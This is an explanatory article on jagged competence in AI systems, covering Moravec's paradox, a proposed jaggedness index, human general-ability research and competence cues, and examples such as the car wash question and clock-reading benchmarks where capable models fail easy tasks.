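# Jagged competence in AI systems and the failure of human competence cues

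## What does it mean to say that AI competence is jagged?

Jagged competence, or jaggedness, means that an AI system does well at some tasks people find hard and fails at some they find easy. Researchers use the term mostly for large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word. In 2024, such models could solve complex mathematics problems and still answer that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9, a combination rarely seen in people.

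Jagged competence matters because people seldom test one another's competence before depending on it. A patient, for example, relies on a dentist's certificate and relaxed manner instead of testing the dentist's knowledge of anatomy. Such shortcuts work tolerably well among people because their abilities tend to go together. An AI system can display many of the same signs, but its abilities may not go together in the same way.

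### Two orders of difficulty

Researchers usually measure a task's human difficulty as the share of people who get it wrong, which lets them rank tasks from easy to hard. Counting a machine's errors on the same tasks produces a second ranking. The more the two rankings disagree, the more jagged the machine looks.

Four tasks from the history of computing show how much depends on which order of difficulty one starts from. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described what chess programs and robots could do at the time. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024), a newsletter issue for the research organisation Epoch AI, Erdil gave dates for when machines succeeded at the other two tasks. The ranks are rough and run from 1 (easiest) to 4 (hardest).

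| Task | Can people do it? | Could computers do it in 1991? | Rank for people | Rank for computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a chess piece | Nearly everyone | Only with a complex, unreliable machine | 1 | 3 |
| Draw a box round every cat in a photograph | Nearly everyone | No; human level came in the 2010s | 2 | 4 |
| Multiply two ten-digit numbers in the head | Few | Yes, since the 1950s | 3 | 1 |
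| Play chess at grandmaster level | Very few | Yes | 4 | 2 |

When the rows are ordered by difficulty for people, the computer's record is jagged, with failure at the easy end and success at the hard end. When the rows are sorted by the last column, the same record becomes smooth, with success on the two easiest tasks, patchy results on the next and failure on the hardest. People's record is now jagged, because they can't do a sum that any computer finishes at once but find cats effortlessly. The abilities of both people and the computer are the same in either order.

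For this reason Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, call jaggedness "inherently anthropocentric". No person is equally good at everything, so these Google DeepMind researchers use the average of a large group of people as the baseline. A model whose strengths and weaknesses match the group's counts as smooth.

They also propose a way to measure jaggedness. For each task, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance of one person's score from the average). The result, z, is the number of standard deviations by which the model leads or trails the average person. They cap z at plus or minus 3 so that one enormous lead does not dominate the result. The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of the z values across all tasks. J is 0 if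 the model leads or trails people by the same margin on every task, however large that margin is.

Morris and colleagues give a worked example with two tests. On AIME 2025, an American mathematics contest with 15 questions, the human average was 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, so z = (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points and the model scored 41%, so z = −1.02. J for the pair is 1.50. For the next model, Gemini 3 Pro, the z values are 2.29 and 0.47, and J falls to 0.91. These figures are meant only to illustrate the method. Two tasks are far too few to characterise a model, and the human baseline consists of experts for the mathematics test but not for the puzzles.

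J can also be high when a machine and people find the same tests hard. Suppose people average 90, 75, 60 and 45 on four tests, with a standard deviation of 10 on each, and a machine scores 90, 85, 80 and 75. The order of difficulty is the same for both, yet the machine's z values are 0, 1, 2 and 3, which gives a J of 1.12, higher than Gemini 3 Pro's. This is because J measures any unevenness in a machine's lead over people. A reversal of the order is a bigger risk for someone deciding what work to hand over, because it breaks the inference "it managed the hard one, so it will manage this".

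### From Moravec's paradox to "jagged intelligence"

People noticed that AI competence was uneven long before they called it jagged. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to get computers to adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Others have since called this Moravec's paradox.

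Moravec described in a 1991 essay how the gap came to light. In the early 1970s, groups at MIT and Stanford attached television cameras and robot arms to their computers. Programs that only reasoned already performed about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. Moravec's explanation was that natural selection has worked on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years but on abstract thought for perhaps a hundred thousand, so people see and move superbly without noticing it but find reasoning hard and do it rather badly.

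Erdil thinks this is partly right but incomplete. Basic communication is also an old skill, yet computers easily beat people at it if one compares only bandwidth. He adds the condition that doing the skill better must have been highly valuable for survival and reproduction. He also suggests, while admitting this is speculative, that the "easy" tasks look easy because people judge difficulty by how far the best performers outdo the ordinary person, and nearly everyone performs about equally well on skills that evolution has refined for long enough.

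Moravec's paradox is disputed. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that nobody has ever tested it. He argues that AI researchers focus on tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, which make good challenges, and tasks that are hard for people and easy for machines, which make useful products. They pay little attention to the many tasks that are easy for both, such as judging the brightness of an image, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Leaving out those tasks makes human and machine difficulty seem to run in opposite directions, even if they don't for tasks in general.

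This looks like a good objection to the strong reading of the paradox, that tasks hard for people are easy for machines. It doesn't affect the weaker claim that human difficulty is an unreliable guide to machine difficulty, which is all that jaggedness requires. Erdil's view is close to this weaker claim. He thinks the two kinds of difficulty correlate weakly at best, but he rejects the view that they are unrelated.

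The word "jagged" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a September 2023 paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Edward McFowland, Ethan Mollick and colleagues. The paper compares management consultants who worked with and without the model GPT-4. The jagged frontier is the uneven boundary between tasks on which AI assistance improves people's work ("inside") and tasks on which it makes the work worse ("outside"). The consultants were given tasks of both kinds. Two tasks that look equally difficult to an experienced worker can lie on opposite sides, even within one assignment, and the worker may not be able to tell in advance which is which.

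Ten months later, Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proposed the phrase "jagged intelligence" in a post of the same name on the social network X. He used it for the "strange, unintuitive" mixture of impressive feats and silly mistakes in the best LLMs. Besides the example of the two decimals, he mentioned models that could identify thousands of species of dogs or flowers but could not tell whether two circles overlapped. In people, he wrote, knowledge and problem-solving abilities are "all highly correlated" and improve together from birth to adulthood.

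Newspapers have since credited the coinage to Karpathy, as The Indian Express did in April 2026, but its origin is a little less clear. O'Toole (2026) reconstructed the exchange of 25 July 2024 in *Phrase: Jagged Intelligence*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list. Three minutes after Karpathy's post, Mollick replied with a link to the consultants paper. Twenty minutes later, Karpathy wrote that he was now doubting himself and might have come across it.

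Karpathy's phrase describes the machine alone, while the frontier describes how using the machine affects a person's work, so it can vary from person to person. A machine translation with a few errors may speed up an editor who knows both languages but mislead a reader who knows only one.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, stated the idea more generally in June 2026. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, she wrote that for people one kind of skill can often predict ability at similar skills, and that "this is not the case in the jagged landscape of AI". Her claim is probably too strong if taken literally.

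### Across tasks, between versions, between runs

*LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on Mitchell's claim. The study tested the scientific creativity of 30 model variants with 155 open-ended questions, such as how one might detect a new fundamental force. Each model produced ideas until one was incoherent or too similar to an earlier one, and its score was the number of ideas. Scores correlated at 0.76 with scores on a general creativity test of the same design, so one skill predicted a neighbouring one fairly well. But the models ranked differently on the two tests, and their strengths differed across scientific fields. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on condensed matter physics and less well on nanoscience, while a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on neuroscience and worse on fundamental physics. These comparisons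 are between models, so they show uneven skill across tasks but not how far it departs from the human order.

AI competence can also vary between near-identical versions of one task. The Yale Review essay describes an experiment in which researchers at Apple added irrelevant remarks to simple word problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The small ones still count, so the answer is 190. Every model did substantially worse on problems with such remarks than on the originals. The software company Salesforce found a similar effect with an old riddle, in which a man must ferry a fox, a chicken and a sack of corn across a river without leaving the fox alone with the chicken or the chicken alone with the corn. In Salesforce's version, the boat holds all three, so he needs only one trip.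 Both of the reasoning models in its example gave the usual answer of several crossings.

A user who has watched a model solve a standard riddle has good reason to expect it to solve an easier riddle in nearly the same words, but the model can fail the easier one. This is jaggedness in a strict sense, since the model performs very differently on two tasks that people find about equally hard, or does much worse on a simpler version of a task.

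The same model can also answer the same question differently on two occasions. An LLM computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary, and chatbot software usually draws the next word at random according to those probabilities. Two runs can diverge at any word, and one may end in a correct answer and the other in a mistake. A model that averages 70% on a ten-question test may answer the same seven questions correctly every time, or it may answer each of the ten correctly in seven runs out of ten. If it always fails the same questions, a user could learn to avoid them. If its errors vary from run to run, the user has to check every answer, because one correct answer does not establish that the model can repeat it.

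Variation between runs of the same task is not strictly jaggedness, because a single task has no order of difficulty to violate. It still matters because a user who sees one wrong answer cannot tell whether the model lacks the skill, was thrown off by the wording or failed by chance. Researchers sometimes use "jaggedness" more broadly. Mathur and colleagues list studies in which a larger model did worse than a smaller one, or in which more reasoning steps lowered accuracy.

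### Cues, trust, reliance and calibration

A competence cue is an observable sign that people use to infer an ability they have not tested. For example, a homeowner hears a plumber identify a fault from the noise in the pipes and concludes that the plumber can also replace the boiler. Fluency, a confident tone, a credential and an earlier success can all serve as cues.

Trust is the belief that someone or something will do what one needs. Parents who think a babysitter would know what to do in a fire trust her, even if they never leave their child with her.

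Reliance is acting on a person's or machine's output, and an observer can measure it. A driver who takes the turn a navigation app recommends is relying on the app, though he may suspect it is wrong and follow it because he has no map. Another driver who thinks highly of the same app may ignore it on a road she knows. So evidence of how much people use an AI system's answers is not by itself evidence of what they believe about the system.

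Calibration is how well confidence matches accuracy. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about seven in ten of the days when she forecast a 70% chance of rain. Trust can be calibrated too. A person's trust in a helper is badly calibrated when it exceeds or falls short of the helper's record on the task at hand.

Morris and colleagues conjecture that jaggedness will upset this last kind of calibration. They think users who see a model excel in one area may overestimate how well it performs in its weakest areas, but their paper reports no experiment on users. A cue is informative about an ability only if it appears more often when the ability is present than when it is absent. Many human cues meet this condition, partly because of general ability, a single underlying factor that accounts for much of the correlation among scores on different tests. Even without knowing the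 theory, observers can treat a person as having more or less of one ability and a task as having more or less of one difficulty, and take a mistake on something easy as strong evidence of low ability.

Human projection is applying the same assumption to an AI, using human difficulty as the scale. If the order of difficulty is different for the AI, an impressive answer may be little evidence that it can answer an easier question, and a foolish mistake may be little evidence that it will fail a harder one. Cues that are informative about people may therefore be uninformative about an AI. Is people's trust in an AI warranted if they base it on such cues?

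## Why does general ability predict specific skills in people?

People who do well on one test of thinking tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. A child with a large vocabulary is more likely than average to be good at arithmetic. But the link is weaker than people often suppose, especially for performance at work.

### One factor behind many tests

In *General Intelligence* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman ranked boys at a preparatory school on four school subjects, musical talent and the ability to tell apart two nearly identical tones. He expressed the agreement between each pair of rankings as a correlation, which is 0 when the rankings are unrelated and 1 when they agree completely.

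| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Telling tones apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Telling tones apart | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

Every correlation is positive. Oddly, the boys' musical talent went together more closely with their Latin and Greek than with their ear for pitch.

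Spearman proposed that each skill draws on a common factor, which he called general intelligence, and on a factor specific to that skill. Psychologists now call the common factor *g*. If two tests share only *g*, their correlation equals the product of their correlations with *g*. For example, tests that correlate 0.9 and 0.7 with *g* should correlate 0.63 with each other.

Spearman underestimated the specific factors, which he thought were tiny, and his main result at this school came from only 22 boys. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) describes the findings of a century of further testing. Tests with similar content, such as two tests of memory, correlate more strongly with each other than with other tests, so there are group abilities broader than a single test but narrower than *g*. But the correlations are still positive across all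 the tests. The psychologist John Carroll re-analysed more than 400 twentieth-century studies and found a general factor in every one, which accounted for around 40% of the differences between people's scores, and sometimes more.

The pattern doesn't seem to be limited to Western cultures. *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations* (Warne and Burningham, 2019) analyzed 97 sets of test results from 52,340 people. Warne told his university, UVU, that they had deliberately looked where intelligence was least likely to appear if it were specific to Western culture. The initial analysis produced a single factor in 71 of the sets. It produced several factors in another 23, but these correlated enough to yield one general factor. On average, the first factor explained 45.9% of the variation in scores.

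A share of 40% implies that a typical test correlates about 0.63 with *g* (the square root of 0.40), and that two tests from different areas correlate about 0.4 with each other. Real data are similar. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* reports correlations of 0.30 to 0.41 between four tests, using scores from about 27,000 people in a large British health study. If scores follow the usual bell curve, someone in the top half on one such test has about a 63% chance of being in the top half on another, which is only slightly better than the 50% expected by chance. One good performance in an unrelated area is therefore weak evidence, and it takes several to learn much about someone's *g*.

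Nobody knows why people's scores on different mental tests correlate. The most common explanation, given in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, is that *g* is a real attribute of a person that causes good or bad performance on every test. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* traces an older alternative to Godfrey Thomson in 1916, in which scores correlate only because any two tests share some basic processes. A word problem and a map, for example, both require holding several facts in mind. Han van der Maas and colleagues suggested in 2006 that abilities help one another grow. For instance, a child who reads well gets more out of a mathematics textbook.

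Which account is right hardly matters for judging people, because the correlation supports the inference under all of them, but it matters a good deal for judging anything else. Each account places the cause in how human minds are made or develop, so correlations among people can't settle whether AI systems have a general factor.

### How well ability tests predict work

Work is a harder test of the idea than school, because a job also calls for diligence, experience and getting on with people. Psychologists measure an ability test's validity for a job as the correlation between workers' scores and their performance, which supervisors usually rate. For many years the standard figure was 0.51, from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021) put it at 0.31 in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*.

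The same data can give such different answers because researchers correct the raw correlation, in this case 0.28, for noise in the supervisors' ratings. Spearman had devised corrections of this kind and tested them with a shooting target. A man and a woman each fired several times at the same series of numbered bands. Their hits correlated only 0.52 because both often missed. But the man's rounds correlated 0.74 with one another and the woman's 0.36, and dividing 0.52 by the square root of 0.74 × 0.36 gives about 1.00, which is correct because they had aimed at the same bands. Hunter assumed that two supervisors' ratings of the same worker correlate 0.60, so he got 0.28 / √0.60 = 0.36.

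The next correction is the disputed one. Employers can only rate people they have hired. If they hired mostly high scorers, the workers' scores lie close together and the correlation shrinks, much as height would predict little about scoring among professional basketball players. Psychologists call this range restriction. Hunter estimated that scores varied only 0.67 times as much among workers as among applicants, and correcting for this raised the correlation from 0.36 to 0.51.

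Sackett and colleagues argue that the spread of test scores among workers could not credibly be as low as 0.67 of the spread among applicants. About 80% of the studies tested people already in the job, and in the rest the employers never saw the scores. Hiring could therefore have narrowed the range that much only if employers had used some other selection method that tracked the test closely. Interviews, work samples and similar methods correlate with ability at about 0.5 at most. At that level the ratio stays at 0.90 or more unless the firm hires fewer than one applicant in ten. A ratio of 0.67 would require a method that correlates at least 0.90 with the test, and employers who hire a very small share of applicants. In 264 later studies of the same kind, the ratio was 0.94. Sackett and colleagues therefore dropped the correction for narrowed range and averaged four large sets of studies,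 which gave a correlation of 0.31 between ability and job performance.

Sackett and colleagues restated their case for a wider readership in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), which drew several replies. Cucina and Hayes, in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, maintain that the lower estimate leads to paradoxes. *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* argues more specifically that employers have long regarded general ability as one of the best predictors, so it is risky to assume that they hired on other grounds. It also criticizes the new estimate for not controlling for job complexity. Complexity matters because ability predicts performance somewhat better in complex jobs, and Hunter's 0.51 came from jobs of medium complexity, while the new estimate covered all jobs.

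The point about hiring seems weaker, because if employers had selected that strongly on ability, the 264 later studies should have shown it too. Studies from this century also give a lower estimate, about 0.22 after correction. However, *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025) still defends the tests for hiring and admissions.

If a test has a validity of 0.51, someone in the top half on the test has a 67% chance of being in the top half at the job, compared with 50% for a coin toss. At a validity of 0.31, the chance is 60%. School results are much more predictable. Deary and colleagues report correlations of up to 0.8 between an intelligence test taken at about 11 and national examinations at 16.

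### Where the inference runs out

Spearman found skills that *g* did not cover. Latin translation and Latin grammar correlated with each other more than either did with French prose and French dictation. After correcting for noise, he estimated a 74% overlap between what the Latin papers shared and what the French papers shared, which left 26% specific to one language. He also noted that the school's best musician was "far from standing high intellectually". Correlations between subjects were smaller at Columbia University than at his school, which he attributed to students choosing their subjects and working hardest at those that served their purpose.

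Specialisation goes much further among experts. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a chess position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. The master placed far more pieces correctly than the beginner when the position came from a real game, but this advantage almost disappeared when the pieces were placed at random. The master had a good memory for chess positions, which is of little use for remembering other things, such as a shopping list.

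Practice in one field also does little for others. Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet reviewed experiments on chess lessons, music lessons and memory training in *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017). The gains in school subjects or general ability were small, and close to zero in studies that gave the comparison group another engaging activity.

Clever children may learn both chess and algebra faster than their classmates, so the two skills are correlated across a class even if practicing chess doesn't improve anyone's algebra. Skill in one field is therefore better evidence of how quickly a person could learn another than of whether they already know it. A brilliant heart surgeon can probably learn tax law, but people shouldn't rely on her to do their accounts until she has. *Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria* reports that the abilities left after psychologists remove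 *g* (general ability) from test scores also predict success at school and work, so people with equal general ability can still suit different jobs.

### The ability model

Observers greatly simplify this when they credit a person with one ability and a task with one difficulty. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) call this the "Ability Model", in which the chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. They add the condition that success on a harder task is stronger evidence of high ability, and failure on an easier task is stronger evidence of low ability.

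The simplest formula with these properties comes from the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who published it in 1960 for scoring tests. It gives the probability P that a person of ability θ succeeds on an item of difficulty b:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

A person's ability and a task's difficulty are on the same scale. The person has a 50% chance of success when the two are equal, 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty, and 95% when it is three units above.

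Suppose an observer knows that a person has either high ability (θ = +1) or low ability (θ = −1) and thinks the two equally likely. The person then tries one item, which is either easy (b = −2) or hard (b = +2).

| | Easy item | Hard item |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a high-ability person fails | 4.7% | 73.1% |
| Chance that a low-ability person fails | 26.9% | 95.3% |
| Chance of high ability after a failure | 15% | 43% |
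| Chance of high ability after a success | 57% | 85% |

The third row follows from the two above it by Bayes' rule. After a failure on the easy item, the chance of high ability is 4.7 / (4.7 + 26.9), or about 15%. After a failure on the hard item, it is 73.1 / (73.1 + 95.3), or about 43%. The low-ability person fails the easy item nearly six times as often as the high-ability person, but the hard item only 1.3 times as often, so failing the hard item is little evidence of low ability.

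Before any evidence, the observer expects a 50% chance of success on a middling item (b = 0). That falls to 34% after the person fails the easy item, but only to 47% after they fail the hard one. People routinely judge each other this way. An accountant who can't work out 10% of a bill loses her client's confidence at once, whereas one who gets an obscure rule on foreign trusts wrong loses very little of it.

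Another agent might also come in a strong and a weak form, but with success that doesn't depend on b. The strong form succeeds 73% of the time on every item, and the weak form 27%. After any failure, the chance that the agent is strong is 27%, whichever item it failed. An observer who still relies on human difficulty will estimate that chance at 15% after a failure on the easy item, which is too low, and at 43% after a failure on the hard item, which is too high. If the agent's order of difficulty were the exact reverse of the human one, failing the "easy" item would barely lower the chance that the agent is strong.

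The model can be wrong about people too. Dreyfuss and Raux give the example of someone who makes basic grammar mistakes in a language that is not their own. A native speaker may take these as a sign of poor education, because no educated native speaker would make them, but the grammar is only "basic" for people who grew up with it. The model also implies that people rank in the same order on every task, which the examples of the musician and the chess master contradict. It is best seen as a fair approximation within one field for people with similar backgrounds. Dreyfuss and Raux tested experimentally whether people also apply it to AI.

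### Why fluency, confidence and credentials carry information

Outside exams, people rarely see someone attempt tasks of known difficulty, so they judge ability from cues. In people, these cues tend to accompany ability for fairly ordinary reasons.

In people, fluent talk about a skill is a sign of the skill partly because the two usually develop together. An apprentice electrician hears about earth faults and load calculations hundreds of times while wiring houses, and people who have never wired a house have few chances to learn to talk about such things correctly. A wide vocabulary also predicts other skills more generally, because vocabulary is one of the skills that tests measure and it correlates with the rest.

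Another reason is that ability is hard to fake. The economist Michael Spence explained how this works for credentials in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Suppose that a certificate raises a worker's lifetime pay by 100 units, and that earning it takes effort equivalent to 60 units of pay for an able person and 120 for a less able one. Only able people will bother, so an employer can infer ability from the certificate even if the course taught nothing useful. If a forger sold convincing copies to anyone for 10 units, everyone would have one and it would no longer be evidence of ability.

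How accurately a cue measures ability also matters. Spearman estimated that common sense was almost pure general intelligence and that mathematics was much less so. Yet he found that a child's rank in the arithmetic class was a more reliable sign of general intelligence than a teacher's impression of the child's "brightness", because examinations measure more consistently than impressions. This is a reason to trust credentials based on tests more than a good manner in an interview.

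Confidence is easier to fake than a certificate, but people still tend to assume that a more confident speaker is better informed. Psychologists call this the confidence heuristic. In a 2004 study, Paul Price and Eric Stone had people compare two imaginary financial advisers who estimated the chances that various shares would rise. People tended to prefer the adviser who stated more extreme probabilities than his record justified, and to think that he knew more.

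Trusting a confident speaker makes sense when speaker and listener want the same thing. Two lost friends who disagree about the way back do well to follow whichever is surer, provided that both are honest about how sure they are. When interests diverge, the prospect of being caught is the main deterrent to bluffing. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues tested this in *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007). Their mock jurors found confident witnesses more believable at first. Once an error came to light, it hurt the credibility of a witness who had been confident about the mistaken point more than that of one who had been unsure, and the unsure witness could even end up more credible.

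In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), Dan Sperber and colleagues argue that relying on what others say as much as people do would be too risky without some defence against error and deceit. They propose that listeners judge whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, and also check whether the content fits what they already believe. Speakers who want to be believed in future therefore have reason to be careful, so their confidence gives the listener some evidence that they are right.

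Checking what a speaker says requires knowledge, and a listener who could check it fully would have little need of the speaker. A patient who can't assess a diagnosis has to rely on the doctor's manner and certificates. How reliable these cues are depends on the doctor's training and on the penalty the doctor would face for being confidently wrong.

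## Where do capable AI systems still fail at easy tasks?

In July 2025, Google's Gemini Deep Think earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Eight months later, the best model on a test of clock reading read only about half of the clocks correctly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* pairs these results to illustrate jagged intelligence. But they come from different companies' models, so they don't establish that any one system is this uneven. Better evidence comes from tests that also have a human score, and from single models that do well at something hard and badly at something easy.

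### The car wash question

In February 2026, a Mastodon user posted a question that four chat assistants had got wrong. The user wants to wash a car at a car wash 50 metres away and must choose whether to walk or drive. All four assistants recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

For *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, a post for the AI company Opper, Wunderlich asked 53 models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, and why. The right answer is "drive", because the car has to be there to be washed. On the first run, 42 models picked "walk", reasoning that the distance was short. When he ran every model ten more times, five picked "drive" every time, 33 never did, and 15 varied. OpenAI's GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, but its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were wrong every time. Opper sells a method for improving answers like these, so it has a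 commercial interest in showing such failures, but it has published the data from every run.

Two models from the search company Perplexity gave the right answer, "drive", on the first run, but their reasoning had little to do with the car. They argued that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them causes pollution. In the ten later runs, one of the two made the same argument each time but picked "walk".

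The survey firm Rapidata put the same choice to 10,000 people for Wunderlich, and 71.5% chose "drive", which is surprisingly low for a question that looks trivial. Commenters on Hacker News, a technology forum, pointed out that Rapidata places its questions in mobile apps as an alternative to watching advertisements and does not reward right answers. One commenter thought the question was ambiguous, because a reader may take it to be about whether such a short drive is worthwhile. Inattention and ambiguity probably both lowered the figure. Still, more than a quarter of people got the question wrong, so it is a weaker example of an easy task than its fame suggests.

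Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how strongly the short distance pulls a model towards walking, using seven models whose internal probabilities anyone can read. Their score is the logarithm of the probability of "walk" minus the logarithm of the probability of "drive", so 0 means the two answers are equally likely and a positive score means "walk" is more likely. They asked the question at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, they did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near.

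Someone who realises that a car wash requires the car will choose to drive at any distance, which would give a flat line below 0 on a graph of score against distance. None of the seven models produced one. Their scores for the car wash fell with distance along almost the same curve as their scores for the coffee shop, only lower by a fairly constant amount. The need for the car was one factor in the models' answers, and a short enough distance could outweigh it. Six of the seven models favoured "walk" at 100 metres and switched to "drive" only at a distance somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

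The seventh, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, favoured "drive" throughout, but its curve had the same shape. Its score for a coffee shop 10 metres away was only +0.9, and the need for the car lowered that by about 2.5, to roughly −1.6. That makes "drive" about five times as likely as "walk". So the model got the right answer with only a weak preference for walking to overcome. This success did not carry over to Wunderlich's test, where the car wash was 50 metres away and the model had to write a reason. There it picked "drive" in one run out of ten.

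Li and colleagues also tried to express how much distance influenced the score, compared with the goal, as a single ratio. They replaced one or the other in the question and compared how much the score changed. Distance mattered 8.7 to 38 times as much as the goal when the new phrase contradicted the old one, but only 1.2 to 19 times as much when the new phrase was neutral, so they treat the result as qualitative.

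Opper's later polls fit the curves. In Opper's *I want to wash my car*, an undated poll of 50 models, 28 of the 44 votes were for walking. When Opper changed the distance to the car wash to 8,500 metres, 44 of 46 votes were for driving. At that distance, a model can correctly choose driving without considering that the car has to be at the car wash.

### Clocks and tangled loops

Clock reading is a cleaner case, because a clock shows only one time. ClockBench, a test by Alek Safar, has 720 questions about 180 clock designs. When it came out in 2025, people read 89.1% of the clocks correctly and the best model read 13.3%, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. By March 2026, GPT-5.4 had reached 50.1%, compared with 90.1% for people, according to Stanford HAI's summary. Its chart gives 50.6% and 90.7%.

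People and models differ even more in the size of their mistakes than in the number. When people misread a clock, their median error was three minutes, while the models' median errors ranged from about one to three hours. The models had trouble reading the clock rather than doing arithmetic with the time. The Decoder reports that models that read a clock correctly could almost always add hours to the time or convert it to another time zone.

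Some models seem to default to the same answer when reading clocks. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) reports that GPT-5 answered "10:10" for more than 20% of photographs of real clocks, and an open model from Alibaba did so for about 73%. Almost none of the clocks in the test showed that time.

Some indirect evidence on newer models comes from *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026), which describes a system that draws clocks showing a requested time. Its developers checked the drawings by having several models read them, and counted a reading as correct if both hands were within 6 degrees of the requested position, which is one minute for the minute hand. On quarter hours, such as 3:15, GPT-5.6's readings matched the requested time for about 72% of the drawings, while people's readings matched for 75% of a smaller sample.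 Both figures include clocks that the system drew wrongly, so GPT-5.6 was probably reading these clocks almost as well as people.

On 960 drawings of other times, however, GPT-5.6's answer matched the intended time for only 50.7%, and Claude Opus 5's, from Anthropic, for 46.7%. A small program built only to read clocks matched it for 77.6%, about as often as before, so the drawings had not become worse. If roughly 78% of the drawings were correct, GPT-5.6 read about two-thirds of those correctly. That is a large improvement on 2025, but well short of what most adults can do.

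Models do even worse when they have to look around an image and keep track of what they have already seen. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) presents 17 kinds of task, such as counting the closed loops in a tangle, with five images of each. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best of six leading models, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of the 85 problems (10.6%), and none from 11 of the 17 kinds. Five images per kind is too few to rank the models, but the 85-point gap between people and GPT-5.5 is not due to chance. The six models' successes overlapped only weakly, so a user could not assume that a problem one model had solved was easy for the others.

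### Strengths in the same models

AI systems made large gains in mathematics and coding over the same period. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of the company's flagship model, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular tool for building websites, tested 17 models on 21 coding tasks, with 63 runs per model. The best two models each succeeded in 58 runs.

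Some of the models with the best results were also tested on easy tasks. In the table, MMMU is a set of university-level questions with diagrams or charts, and Arena is a website where people vote between the answers of two unnamed models.

| Model | Strong result | Weak result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.2% on MMMU (best human expert: 88.6%) | 32.2% on ClockBench (people: 90.7%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Top of the Arena ranking in March 2026 | 8.9% on ClockBench (people: 90.7%) |
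| Claude Fable 5 | 57 of 63 coding runs for Ruby on Rails | 3 of 85 on the active-observer test (people: 96.1%) |

Gemini 3.1 Pro is the most informative of the three because both of its results involve images. It interprets engineering diagrams about as well as the best human expert but misreads two out of three clocks, so a general weakness with images doesn't explain its failures. Claude Opus 4.6 was one of the five models that correctly chose "drive" in all ten of Wunderlich's runs of the car wash question, but it can't be trusted to read a clock.

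A more expensive version of a model may not help either. On an earlier leaderboard for ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8%, while GPT-5 Pro, which costs more and reasons for longer, scored 11.1%.

### How people choose the failures

Such examples can't show how often AI systems fail at easy tasks, because people chose them for being failures. If a model answers 99.9% of easy questions correctly and its users ask ten million of them a day, it will give 10,000 wrong answers a day, and the funniest will spread. The funniest errors from a far less accurate model would be no funnier, so the errors that spread are weak evidence of the failure rate.

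Formal tests have a milder version of this problem. Safar built ClockBench to be easy for people and hard for AI, and a test that models already passed would have attracted little attention. Narayanan makes much the same complaint about Moravec's paradox, that researchers neglect tasks that are easy for both people and AI.

The car wash question seems to be much harder for models than other trick questions of its kind. Li and colleagues wrote 142 everyday questions in which a tempting shortcut conflicts with an unstated condition. For example, the nearest pharmacy may be unable to fill the prescription. Average accuracy across 14 models was 84.2%, while only 21% of Wunderlich's models got the car wash question right on the first run. The comparison is loose because the two sets of models differ.

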